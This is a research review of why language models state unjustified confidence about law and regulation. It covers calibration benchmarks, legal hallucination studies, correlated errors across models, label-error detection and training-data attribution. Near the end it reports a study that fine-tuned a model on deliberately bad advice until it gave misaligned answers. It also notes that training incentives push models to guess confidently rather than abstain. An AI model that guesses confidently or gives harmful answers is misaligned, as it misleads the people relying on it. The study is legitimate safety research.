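The tone of training material could affect how certain a model sounds when it states a rule, as well as which rule it learns. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) discusses earlier work suggesting that a model's stated confidence imitates language in its training data and does not reflect real uncertainty.

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, investigated this with a method called TracVC, which needs a model with public training data:

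1. The model answers a question and then gives the probability that its answer is correct.
2. A search by matching words finds ten training texts that resemble the question and answer, and ten that resemble the request for a probability and the model's reply.
3. The researchers calculate a gradient for each text, which is the direction in which training on that text would change the model. They compare it with the gradient for the model's own answer and statement of confidence. The closer the match, the more the text should push the model towards that statement.
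4. They pair each text about the question with each text about confidence and count which has the closer match.

The ratio of wins is above 1 if texts about the question have more influence, and below 1 if texts that merely talk about confidence do. Xia and colleagues used 4,817 questions from five benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining texts | Later training texts | Both | Comparisons won by texts about the question |
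|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 59% |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 54% |

The last column converts the combined ratio into a share. In OLMo2-13B, texts that contained words such as "confidence" had slightly more influence than texts about the subject of the question. Xia and colleagues conclude that models may learn how to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. Three models are too few to show that model size is responsible.

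The method has several weaknesses. Gradient similarity takes little compute to estimate, but Xia and colleagues note that such estimates sometimes poorly predict the effect of retraining a model without a given text. The search misses passages that explain the same fact in different words, and ten texts are a tiny sample of a training corpus. A single text can also belong to both groups.

The ratios also barely changed when the researchers left the stated probability out of the calculation. They were 0.75 for OLMo2-13B and 1.41 for OLMo2-7B. The researchers treat this as a sign of robustness. It also means the ratio depends little on which probability the model gave, so it can't explain why a model gives 95% instead of 60%.

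The comparison is a poor fit for exam rationales in particular. A rationale such as "Saturdays and Sundays are not business days" expresses certainty without mentioning confidence. If TracVC found this rationale at all, it would count the sentence as a text about the question. A model whose certainty came from the false rationale would then get a high ratio and appear well grounded.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of models' overconfidence to a small set of internal components that respond little to whether the answer is correct. Adjusting only ten of them improved calibration considerably. All the models had been through instruction training, which may increase overconfidence.

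Small models may be bad subjects for testing whether tone affects confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. Flawed rationales could hardly raise their stated confidence further, so an experiment on such a model could miss a real effect of tone.

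A model's stated confidence can still help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models the same 100 trivia questions. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had the higher stated confidence about 96% of the time for one model and 94% for the other. Agreement across three extra samples ranked the right answer higher less often, at 77% and 79%. These figures are imprecise because the models made only nine and eight errors. They also measure how well confidence ranks answers, not whether it is calibrated. Rewording the request changed the stated confidence by 4 to 8 points on average.

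Researchers could separate the effects of tone and content by training copies of a model on four versions of the same practice questions, with right or wrong rules in either unhedged or hedged wording. If unhedged wording raised the model's stated confidence for both right and wrong rules but didn't change its answer probabilities, tone would be responsible for the added confidence. If the wrong rules made wrong answers more probable in both wordings, the content would be causing the errors, and adding hedges to the rationales would not fix them.

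## How well calibrated current models are on law and regulation

Tests of finished chatbots can show how often they are confidently wrong about the law, but not where the errors came from. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three chatbots on Indian contract law in the first quarter of 2026. It used 60 short scenarios written from established cases, with names and dates removed. Fifty covered long-standing rules, and ten covered a 2018 amendment to the Specific Relief Act, which limited judges' discretion to refuse to order a party to carry out its contract.

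John and colleagues prompted each chatbot to act as a senior jurist with the standing of a Supreme Court judge and to give a definitive verdict, a statutory authority and a confidence rating from 1 to 10. They counted a wrong answer with a rating of at least 9 as a high-confidence error, and divided the number of these errors by 60, the total number of questions.

| | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Meta AI |
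|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 53 | 46 | 41 |
| Correct on the ten amendment questions | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Wrong answers | 7 | 14 | 19 |
| Wrong answers rated 9 or 10 | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| High-confidence error rate | 6.7% | 15.0% | 31.7% |
| Average rating of all answers | 9.4 | 8.8 | 9.1 |

The researchers used the consumer versions of the chatbots. ChatGPT ran GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced, and Perplexity ran its own Sonar model with live web search. The researchers used Meta AI through WhatsApp, which did not show the model version, so nobody can repeat that part of the test exactly.

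In one scenario, a seller breaks a contract and the buyer immediately pays a third party to complete the deal, without giving the seller written notice. The buyer then sues for the cost. Under section 20 of the amended act, the buyer cannot recover it without first giving at least 30 days' notice. Perplexity cited a seven-day "cure period" that does not exist. Under the marking scheme, any answer with a wrong notice period fails, even if it correctly denies the claim. This is sensible because the invented rule would wrongly let a buyer who had given ten days' notice recover the cost.

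Another scenario depended on whether the amendment applies to contracts made before it. India's Supreme Court held in 2022 that it did not, but recalled that judgment in late 2024 and left the question open. Meta AI treated the question as settled and rated its confidence at 10.

John and colleagues suggest that the many older judgments in the models' training data outweigh the new statute. Their scores support this only weakly. Each chatbot got just one more scenario right out of the ten about damages and contract terms than out of the ten about the amendment, although the law on damages and contract terms had not changed in the same way.

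### What a ten-point rating can show

The prompt did not define the rating scale, so a 9 out of 10 does not necessarily mean 90% confidence. John and colleagues therefore present their rate as a measure of risk, not calibration. The prompt also cast the model as a top judge and required a definitive verdict, which may have raised the ratings.

Meta AI's ratings still show that a user couldn't have relied on them to choose which answers to check. All its wrong answers had ratings of at least 9, and its overall average was 9.1, so its right answers can't have averaged more than about 9.2.

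The high-confidence error rate also combines accuracy and confidence. ChatGPT's rate is less than half of Perplexity's, mainly because ChatGPT made half as many errors. The share of wrong answers with a high confidence rating was similar, at 57% for ChatGPT and 64% for Perplexity. The sample is also small, with only four high-confidence errors from ChatGPT in 60 questions, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 16%.

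### Measurements since 2024

Many papers on legal AI still cite Dahl and colleagues' 2024 study of how language models answer questions about US federal court cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) gives the study's hallucination rates as 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2, both of which are now several generations old.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, had eight generations of ChatGPT draft legal documents and checked more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or had a different name. The share of false citations fell from about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

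A broader benchmark measures whether models admit that they don't know something. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 difficult factual questions in six fields, including law, and told models that it was better to admit ignorance than to answer wrongly. They define the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully correct:

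hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

In November 2025, GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score in law and overall, largely because it abstained more often when it couldn't answer correctly.

On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of questions correctly, even though the company has removed questions that had become too easy. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so about 12% of its answers must be wrong. That is more than half of the 21% it does not get fully right. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. A low rate does not require much knowledge, since the model in third place, at 8%, has only 1.7 billion parameters. All these figures cover the six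 fields together.

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, ran a similar test on law alone, using smaller current models. Each of 5,314 questions showed a passage from a US court opinion that cited a case, and the model had to choose which of five holdings (legal rulings) the court had cited that case for. In a second version, Demir added the option "none of these" and, in 1,670 questions, replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case.

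| Model | Correct in the original test | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |

In the main test, these models were not asked how confident they were. They ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so the companies' strongest models might do better.

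The strongest models do well on legal exams, but exam results rarely include the models' confidence in their answers. In *GPBam* (2026), 32 models wrote legal opinions on 81 German public-law cases without looking anything up. Claude Opus 5 scored 76 out of 100 and Gemini 3.7 Flash 67, while the next model scored 44. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scores on all four multiple-choice Indian law exams tested. Neither result shows whether the models could tell which of their answers were wrong. None of these studies gives an expected calibration error (ECE) for a leading current model on mortgage, tax or securities rules.

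### Reasoning and confidence

Fu, Conde and colleagues reported in *Multiple Choice Questions* (January 2025) that models become more confident when they reason before answering, and that the increase is larger for wrong answers than for right ones. They gave seven models the MMLU questions twice, once asking for only a letter and once asking for step-by-step reasoning first. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen letter.

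Reasoning worsened the ECE for five of the seven models. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.11 to 0.28. The exceptions were GPT-4o, which improved slightly from 0.13 to 0.11, and GPT-4o-mini. But reasoning also changed some answers, often for the better. When Fu and colleagues looked only at questions where a model chose the same letter with and without reasoning, the ECE rose for all seven models, including GPT-4o, where it went from 0.07 to 0.09. This is probably because the written reasoning has usually determined the letter before the model outputs it.

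Reasoning may not have the same effect on newer models, which companies train to reason at length. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that reasoning models gave more nuanced confidence estimates than other models, but that models were still overconfident on average, most of all on difficult tests, and underconfident on easy ones. These results do not contradict Fu and colleagues, because stated confidence and the probability a model assigns to an answer letter are different measures.

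In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether six open reasoning models' answers were right, using the models' output or internal activity. About 40% of the test questions were legal. Averaged over all subjects, the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.148. The method that best separated right answers from wrong ones ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Demir also cites AbstentionBench, a 2025 study in which training models to reason sometimes made them worse at abstaining.

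None of these studies compares the same current model with and without reasoning on legal questions. Fu and colleagues' finding is well supported for the probabilities older models assign to answer letters, but it may not hold for the confidence a current chatbot states to a user.

### Six explanations for a confident legal error

Wrong exam material is only one possible reason for a confident mistake about the law. Each explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern of errors:

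| Possible cause | Predicted pattern |
|---|---|
| Thin coverage | Errors on rules that few texts discuss, with wrong answers that vary between samples and between models |
| Superseded law | Errors on rules that have changed, with answers that used to be right |
| Confused jurisdictions | Answers that are right somewhere else, and fewer errors when the question names the place |
| Post-training | Excess confidence in every subject, and better calibration in the same model before this training |
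| Incentives to guess | Answers where the model should abstain, and fewer of them when the prompt sets a penalty for mistakes |
| Wrong teaching material | The same wrong option in different models, matching the one that flawed keys give |

In *TW-LegalBench* (2026), nearly all models did best on constitutional law and worse on administrative law, which has many obscure statutes. This is some evidence that thin coverage in the training data causes errors, but those statutes also change often, so superseded law could explain the same result. Liu and colleagues' citation counts are harder to explain by thin coverage alone. GPT-4o models cited less famous cases than any other generation of models, yet the mid-2024 versions had the lowest rate of false citations.

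The best evidence on superseded law comes from Thailand. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) examined 156,650 court decisions and found that about half cited law that has since changed. In a 2014 case, the court denied a dead woman's sister a lump sum from the social security fund because the statute did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added siblings, so a model that relies on today's text gets this case wrong.

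The researchers gave 13 open models the correct section of the law in either the version in force at the time or the current one. When a section had been amended, scores were 0.25 points lower on a ten-point scale with the current version. Amendments that changed the rule lowered scores by 0.45 points, while changes of wording did not lower them. The models still cited the right section number, so a check of their citations would not reveal the problem. Because the experiment supplied the text in the prompt, it doesn't show how often models recall an old rule from training.

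These studies do not isolate confusion between jurisdictions. A tester could check for it by asking how long the right of rescission lasts when a lender never delivers the required notice, first without naming a state and then under the Massachusetts statute. A model that answered "three years" both times would be applying the federal limit to the Massachusetts statute, which allows four years.

Post-training can make a model overconfident without changing what it knows about the law. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares a model's confidence in the same answer when it came from the model and when it came from a user. For one group of wrong answers, the model's confidence was close to zero when the user gave them and up to 60% when the model did. Bad teaching material can't easily explain that difference, since the answers are the same in both cases.

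Training can also improve calibration greatly without removing the errors. Demir fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on correctly labelled court holdings. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.504 to 0.023, but it still chose a holding in 38% of the questions where none was right.

Incentives to guess probably contributed to GPT-5's hallucination rate of 81%. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) similarly argues that training rewards financial models more for specific, confident answers than for admitting ignorance. These incentives explain why a model answers when it does not know, but not why it would consistently choose the same wrong answer.

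The same mistake can also have several causes. A model that gives Tuesday as the rescission deadline may have learned from questions with wrong answer keys, applied another regulation's definition of "business day", or assumed the term has its ordinary meaning. An exemption threshold of $71,900 could come from an old government page or from an old flashcard, which would be wrong teaching material because it states superseded law.

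### When different models make the same mistake

If errors in exam-preparation material cause models' mistakes, the most distinctive sign should be that models choose the same wrong option. But models often agree on wrong answers in other subjects too, so agreement alone is weak evidence of bad exam material.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer much more often than chance, which would be a third of the time with three wrong options. Agreement is especially high between accurate models and between models from the same company. Two closely related Llama models agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

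*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with Claude models on difficult science questions. The models gave some of the same wrong answers, and each gave them consistently when asked repeatedly. The paper lists shared pretraining biases, common misconceptions and faulty questions as possible reasons.

In one question from Demir's test, all six generative models chose a tempting wrong option, though no flawed answer key was involved. The passage concerned a court that would not create a remedy in hindsight. Demir had replaced the true holding with one from another case that also mentioned a remedy and a late claim.

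Models may also agree on an answer marked wrong because the benchmark's key is wrong and they are right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions without web access. Accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring highest. Experts reviewed every question, but most areas of law had only one reviewer. If 2% of the keys were wrong, as in the MMLU sample of professional law, about six questions would be affected. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed about 29 questions, so up to about a fifth of its apparent errors could be correct answers.

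Accuracy and calibration scores cannot separate these explanations because they don't record which wrong answer the model gave. Suppose two models each answer 100 regulatory questions with 95% confidence and get 80 right. One gives outdated figures on 20 questions about dollar thresholds, and the other fails to count Saturday on 20 questions about rescission periods. Both have an accuracy of 80% and an ECE of 0.15, but they need different corrections.

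A high accuracy score may not show that a model knows the rule. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) gave models the answer options, but not the questions, from a Ukrainian exam for judges. After Ovcharov removed the items that Claude Haiku 4.5 could reliably answer this way, GPT-5.6 still got 51.5% of the remaining 8,128 right, twice the rate expected from guessing. It showed no sign of having memorised the exam, so it probably picked up clues in the options. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) describes a stricter test on Taiwanese bar questions, which checks for both the right answer and the supporting statute.

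A better test of whether these errors come from teaching material would compare two groups of rules with equally tempting misreadings. Online practice questions would often contain the misreading for rules in the first group, but state the rule correctly for those in the second. If models from several companies chose the misreading much more often in the first group, shared common sense could not fully explain the errors. The tester would also need to record how answers vary between samples and whether they change when the question gives a date or place.

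### Access to the statute or to search

Giving a model the text of the law should help with most causes of factual error, because the text supplies obscure rules, replaces outdated ones and contradicts false ones. In the Thai benchmark, 27 of 33 models scored higher with a tool for searching the statutes in force than from memory, but six scored lower. Even the best model scored only 7.78 out of 10 with the tool.

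Older models often misread the law even when the relevant article was in the prompt. *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (Le, 2026) had four models explain 60 articles of Vietnamese law in plain language, twice each. Reviewers found 48 cases where GPT-4o had oversimplified a rule and 41 where Claude 3 Opus had misinterpreted one. Newer models probably do better, but GPT-4o's most common fault was stating a rule without its conditions, which is also common in flashcards.

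Models given the same text can also differ in how often they abstain instead of answering wrongly. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), GPT-4o and a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters each answered about 85% of questions correctly when they had the full statute. GPT-4o abstained on most of the rest and was wrong on 1.3%. The Qwen model was wrong on about 9.5%, about seven times as often, a difference that accuracy scores alone don't show.

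How often a retrieval system hallucinates also depends on the model that reads the retrieved text. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) compares systems that look up passages before answering questions on European data protection and civil law. Systems using GPT-5 had low hallucination rates, including 0% in several settings, whereas one using the small Llama 3 8B reached 46.6% on general research questions about data protection.

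Searching the open web is less reliable than supplying the statute because the search can return the faulty exam-preparation material. Perplexity had web access when it invented the seven-day period, though the audit doesn't show which pages it found. *ICBCBench* (2026), a test of financial research tasks, reports calibration errors above 80% for several systems built to search the web and write reports. Only six systems were both accurate and well calibrated.

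Supplying the statute can also help diagnose an error. If a model answers "Tuesday" from memory but "Monday" when given the definition of a business day, the error comes from what it learned, not from how it counts days. That result would not show whether the model had learned a false rule from exam questions or had never learned the exception for rescission, because the definition would correct both.

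## Finding and handling wrong material in training data

A false rule is hard to remove from a trained model, so a developer has good reason to look for wrong exam questions before training. No published filter for this purpose is known. The closest methods come from work on cleaning benchmarks and labelled data sets, and most check only the answer key. Such a check would accept a rescission question about a Monday signing, because the key is right even if the rationale wrongly leaves Saturday out of the count of business days.

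### Models as exam candidates

Practice questions from the web lack response data, but a developer can create it by having many models answer them. The simplest check for wrong answer keys is to review the questions that almost every model gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) did this with 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams. A hand review of every question that at most one model answered correctly found two wrong keys, both among the 25 questions from a high-school exam. The other flagged questions were hard, or depended on an image or an earlier question.

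Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a more refined statistic on 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, with 114 models as the candidates. They describe the chance that a model gives the marked answer as:

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so as ability increases, P moves from a floor, c, towards a ceiling, d, which should be close to 1 for a sound question. Land and Bikel fitted each question twice, once with d set to 1 and once with d set to 0. If the second version fits better, stronger models choose the marked answer less often, just as the strong candidates in the earlier example avoided the Tuesday key.

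Excluding questions of taste, 95% of the 200 most suspicious labels were wrong. However, another model, GPT-5.4, decided which labels were wrong after reading arguments from models on both sides. The method also needs a large panel of models. Among the 100 most suspicious labels, the share that was wrong fell from 98% with all 114 models to 90% with 29 and 71% with seven.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, flagged 50 questions in each of nine benchmarks because models' results on them correlated poorly with results on the other questions. Human reviewers found real flaws in up to 84% of the 50, depending on the benchmark, including wrong answer keys, ambiguous wording and faulty grading software. In a set of Thai exams, software that read scanned pages had mistaken the numeral seven for a three, which removed the correct option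 from one question. Truong and colleagues recommend using results from 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

Both methods assume that stronger models are more likely to be right. Land and Bikel's statistic flagged six of 165 expert-written science questions whose keys they took to be correct. On those six, weak models guessed, while strong models chose the same plausible wrong option. A wrong key can produce the same pattern, so the models' answers alone aren't enough to identify one.

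Agreement among models causes a worse problem. Before fitting, Land and Bikel removed 1,685 questions on which every generative model gave the same answer, usually the one marked correct. Removing them is sensible if the models are right, but if every model had learned to answer "Tuesday", this step would remove the miskeyed rescission question and nobody would review it.

### Keys that models confidently reject

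A developer with fewer models can also use the models' confidence to find wrong labels. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) combined the predictions of four models, each run with four prompts, and looked for labels that differed from the combined prediction. They used 640 examples from four datasets that record whether one text is factually consistent with another. Two of the researchers then reviewed the disagreements without seeing the original label or the models' prediction.

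| Data set | Labels the models disagreed with | Labels found to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| Fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

The range in the last column, 6% to 21%, is the share of all labels that turned out to be wrong. One of the paper's captions mistakenly gives it as the share of label errors that the models detected. The detection rate is unknown, because the reviewers looked only at disagreements and would have missed any wrong label that the models accepted.

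Fewer than half of all the disagreements were label errors, but the share rose to more than two-thirds when the models' confidence was above 95%. Nahum and colleagues also changed the training labels for a smaller model. Switching the labels that the models most confidently rejected improved its results by up to 4%, more than deleting those examples did.

Truong and colleagues got a higher figure with a single model. OpenAI's o1 reviewed 100 school mathematics questions, along with their keys and some other models' answers, and identified faulty ones with 98% precision. But about 93% of the faults were in the grading software, which, for example, rejected "15.0" when the key was "15". Only about one question had a wrong key, so the test gives almost no evidence of how well o1 finds wrong keys.

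### Confident learning

A fixed confidence threshold works badly if a model is habitually surer of some labels than others. Confident learning adjusts for this. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a procedure that works with any classifier:

1. Train the classifier on part of the data and predict the labels of the rest. Repeat with different parts until every example has a prediction from a classifier that never saw its label.
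2. For each label, average the probability that the classifier gives it across the examples that carry it. This average is the label's threshold.
3. Count an example as a likely error if the probability of some other label reaches that label's threshold. If several labels qualify, take the most probable.
4. Remove the likely errors and train again, giving more weight to labels that lost many examples.

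A developer could turn practice questions into statements, such as "Saturday counts towards this deadline", and label each one true or false. The letters A to D can't serve as labels because C means something different in every question. Suppose a classifier gives the statements labelled true an average probability of 0.80 for "true". A statement labelled false would then probably be mislabelled if the classifier gave "true" a probability of 0.85, but not if it gave 0.70.

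Northcutt and colleagues' method beat seven others on a standard set of photographs with added label errors. However, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the examples the method flagged in a related set with its original labels did not match the errors people recognised.

The method's main weakness for exam material is its assumption that the chance of a wrong label depends on the true label and not on the particular example. The Saturday mistake breaks this assumption because it appears only when a Saturday falls inside the period. If most statements about such periods carried the wrong label, the classifier would learn the false rule and flag the correctly labelled minority as errors.

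### When the checker has learned the same mistake

A model that learned the Saturday mistake from exam pages will approve exam pages that repeat it. Adding a second model helps only as far as the two make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express this with a standard formula. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that two models accept, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is:

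FA = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, they would both accept the same false claim only 4% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues read each model's verdict from its internal activity and found an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. With these correlations, both models would accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time if they were from the same family and 8.2% if they were from different families.

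Their measurements on 15 open models also showed little benefit from pairing different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' internal activity, but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. For the worst pairs, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted in their written answers were false. That figure would be lower for a typical question bank, because the tests matched every true claim with a false one and most exam keys are right.

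Larger panels have the same problem. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading models together provided about as much independent information as two. Using more capable models may not help either, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' errors become more alike as their capability rises.

A contradiction check can expose some shared errors without anyone knowing the right answer. A tester asks a model whether Saturday counts towards the rescission period and, separately, whether it does not. If the model says yes to both, one answer must be wrong. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, contradictions of this kind revealed 30% to 78% of the errors that two models shared in their written answers, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes. But a model that has thoroughly learned the false rule accepts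 the false statement and rejects the true one, so its answers are as consistent as those of a model that has learned the correct rule.

Most wrong exam keys are plausible, and plausible errors are also harder to catch. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) gave a model wrong answers to 1,929 questions and measured how well it told them from right ones. The model's sensitivity score was 5.08 for answers to unrelated questions but only 2.57 for plausible alternatives.

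### Checking a rationale against the law

Checking rationales against the text of the regulation avoids this circularity, because the text does not depend on what models have learned. A checker would split a rationale into claims and compare each with the relevant provision. EstatePass's wrong rationale contains at least three claims: the borrower has three business days, Saturdays are not business days, and the deadline therefore moves past the weekend. The first is correct, the second contradicts the definition in Regulation Z, and the third depends on the second. Comparing each claim with the regulation would catch the false rationale for a Monday signing, which a check of the key would miss. For rules about deadlines, a short program could also calculate the date.

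The closest test of checking by date comes from French tax law. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, collected 32,436 versions of tax-code articles, with dates from 1938 to 2031. One article had a corporate tax rate of 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019 and 25% from 2022. Eleven models answered 209 questions about the law on a given date:

| What the models could use | Correct answers |
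|---|---|
| Memory only | 3.0% |
| A search of the current law | 2.7% |
| A search of all versions by date | 98.3% |

The first two figures are low by design, because Cymbler and colleagues kept only questions that every model had failed from memory, and the current law does not contain the answer to all but one of these questions. The 98.3% is more informative, but about 84% of the questions named the relevant article, whereas a practice rationale often names neither the article nor the date.

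Cymbler and colleagues scored the answers with fixed rules that look for the article number and the right figure. They didn't use a model as the judge because it might accept a figure from the wrong year if it had learned the same one. Fixed rules suit the exemption thresholds in the Truth in Lending Act, where the checker only has to compare a figure such as $71,900 with the amount for the right year. They work less well for conditions. For example, whether "any Borrower" is too broad depends on an exception elsewhere in the regulation, which a model or a lawyer has to find. A model given the exception in its prompt relies less on memory, but it can still misread the text.

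The checker also has to choose the right date. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that the version that applies usually depends on when the relevant events happened, but some new rules also apply to earlier events. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) adds that a rule may take effect on a different date from the one on which an official system records it. Even a version in force on the right date may not apply to the case, so *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) uses separate search commands for validity and applicability.

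Marking an undated flashcard only as right or wrong would lose information. A checker could instead report the period when the card was correct, such as "until 31 December 2025" for the $71,900 threshold. This would distinguish superseded law from a rule that was never law.

### Copies that look like agreement

A developer can use MinHash to find copies of a flashcard so that they don't count as separate sources. MinHash reduces each text to a small set of numbers, and the share of numbers that match between two texts estimates the share of short word sequences they have in common. This makes it practical to search billions of pages.

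Suppose two flashcards each contain 100 different five-word sequences and are identical except that one gives the deadline as Monday and the other as Tuesday. If the day is in the middle of the text, it appears in five sequences, so the cards share 95 of 105 distinct sequences, or about 90%. A deduplication program would probably treat them as copies. If it then kept one at random, it might delete the correct card.

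A safer procedure would group the copies before deleting any, then compare their answer keys. If the keys in a group conflicted, the group would go to a reviewer. If they agreed, the group would count as one source. This procedure would not find a mistake that several authors made independently, or copies that a chatbot had reworded.

Ordinary deduplication may leave many copies in place. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), FineWeb's developers removed near-copies within each snapshot of the web but not between snapshots. A flashcard that stays online for years could therefore enter this large open set of web text once per snapshot. In benchmarks, Land and Bikel traced some wrong labels to older benchmarks, whose mistakes later ones had copied into many variants of the same question.

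### What educational filters reward

Developers already filter web pages for quality, and exam preparation might pass these filters because it looks like teaching. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a widely used filtered dataset, FineWeb-Edu. A Llama model scored 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a smaller model was trained on those scores. The developers used the smaller model to filter 15 trillion tokens, and kept the 1.3 trillion in pages that scored at least 3. Models trained on the filtered pages did much better on MMLU and other educational benchmarks.

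Under the scoring instructions, text scores higher if it is relevant to school subjects, coherent and clearly written, and exercises with solutions count in its favor. The instructions include no criterion for whether the content is true. Text is also scored on whether it suits schoolchildren, so the filter may reject many mortgage questions as too advanced, whether or not they are correct.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much style alone affects a page's FineWeb-Edu score. They had a model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without adding or removing facts. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. The score for a customer's review of a cup of tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76.

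This shows that the filter favors form, but it may also respond to truth, because the model that produced the original scores may have marked down obvious falsehoods without being told to. Scoring pairs of rationales that differ only in whether Saturday counts would test this directly.

Filters of this type are still used. *IMU-1* (2026) used the FineWeb-Edu scorer to select web text for a small language model and raised the required score later in training. But the benefit may not carry over to larger models. In *The Magic Correlations* (2026), models with 240 million parameters were 5.0 points more accurate on inference tasks when trained on FineWeb-Edu than when trained on another web data set, but models with one billion parameters were 4.4 points less accurate.

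### Tracing a behaviour to its training examples

Training-data attribution starts from what a model does and estimates which examples caused it. The standard formula for the influence of a training example m on a behaviour φ is:

influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₘ

The term ∇ℓₘ is the gradient of the example's loss, and ∇φ is the direction that strengthens the behaviour. H describes how the total loss curves around the trained model, and its inverse adjusts for how much a change in each direction would raise the loss on the rest of the data. H is far too large to compute exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it or compare the two gradients without it, as TracVC does.

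Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, checked such estimates by retraining. They took the deliberately wrong advice on cars, careers and education that OpenAI researchers had used to study emergent misalignment, and fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on about 5,900 examples from one subject at a time. They then removed a fifth of the examples, retrained the model, and measured how often it gave harmful answers to 44 unrelated questions. For career advice, the approximate results were:

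| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| A random 20% | 45% |
| The most influential 20% | 40% |
| The least influential 20% | 55% |

Removing the most influential examples reduced misalignment by only five points. The remaining bad advice still produced most of the effect, and even a random 5% of the data caused about as much misalignment as the whole set. Paulo and colleagues did not test giving influential examples less weight, but they did test giving them more. Repeating the top 1% until it filled the usual number of training steps restored most of the misalignment, while repeating the bottom 1% hardly raised it.

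Influence is also different from wrongness. In a mixture of half good and half bad advice, an ordinary harm filter ranked a random bad example above a random good one more than 99.9% of the time, while attribution did so 92% of the time. That filter would be little use on exam questions, since harm filters in earlier tests missed almost all the false but harmless facts. Attribution might miss wrong exam material too, because the most influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, whereas a typical bad rationale is overconfident but subtly wrong.

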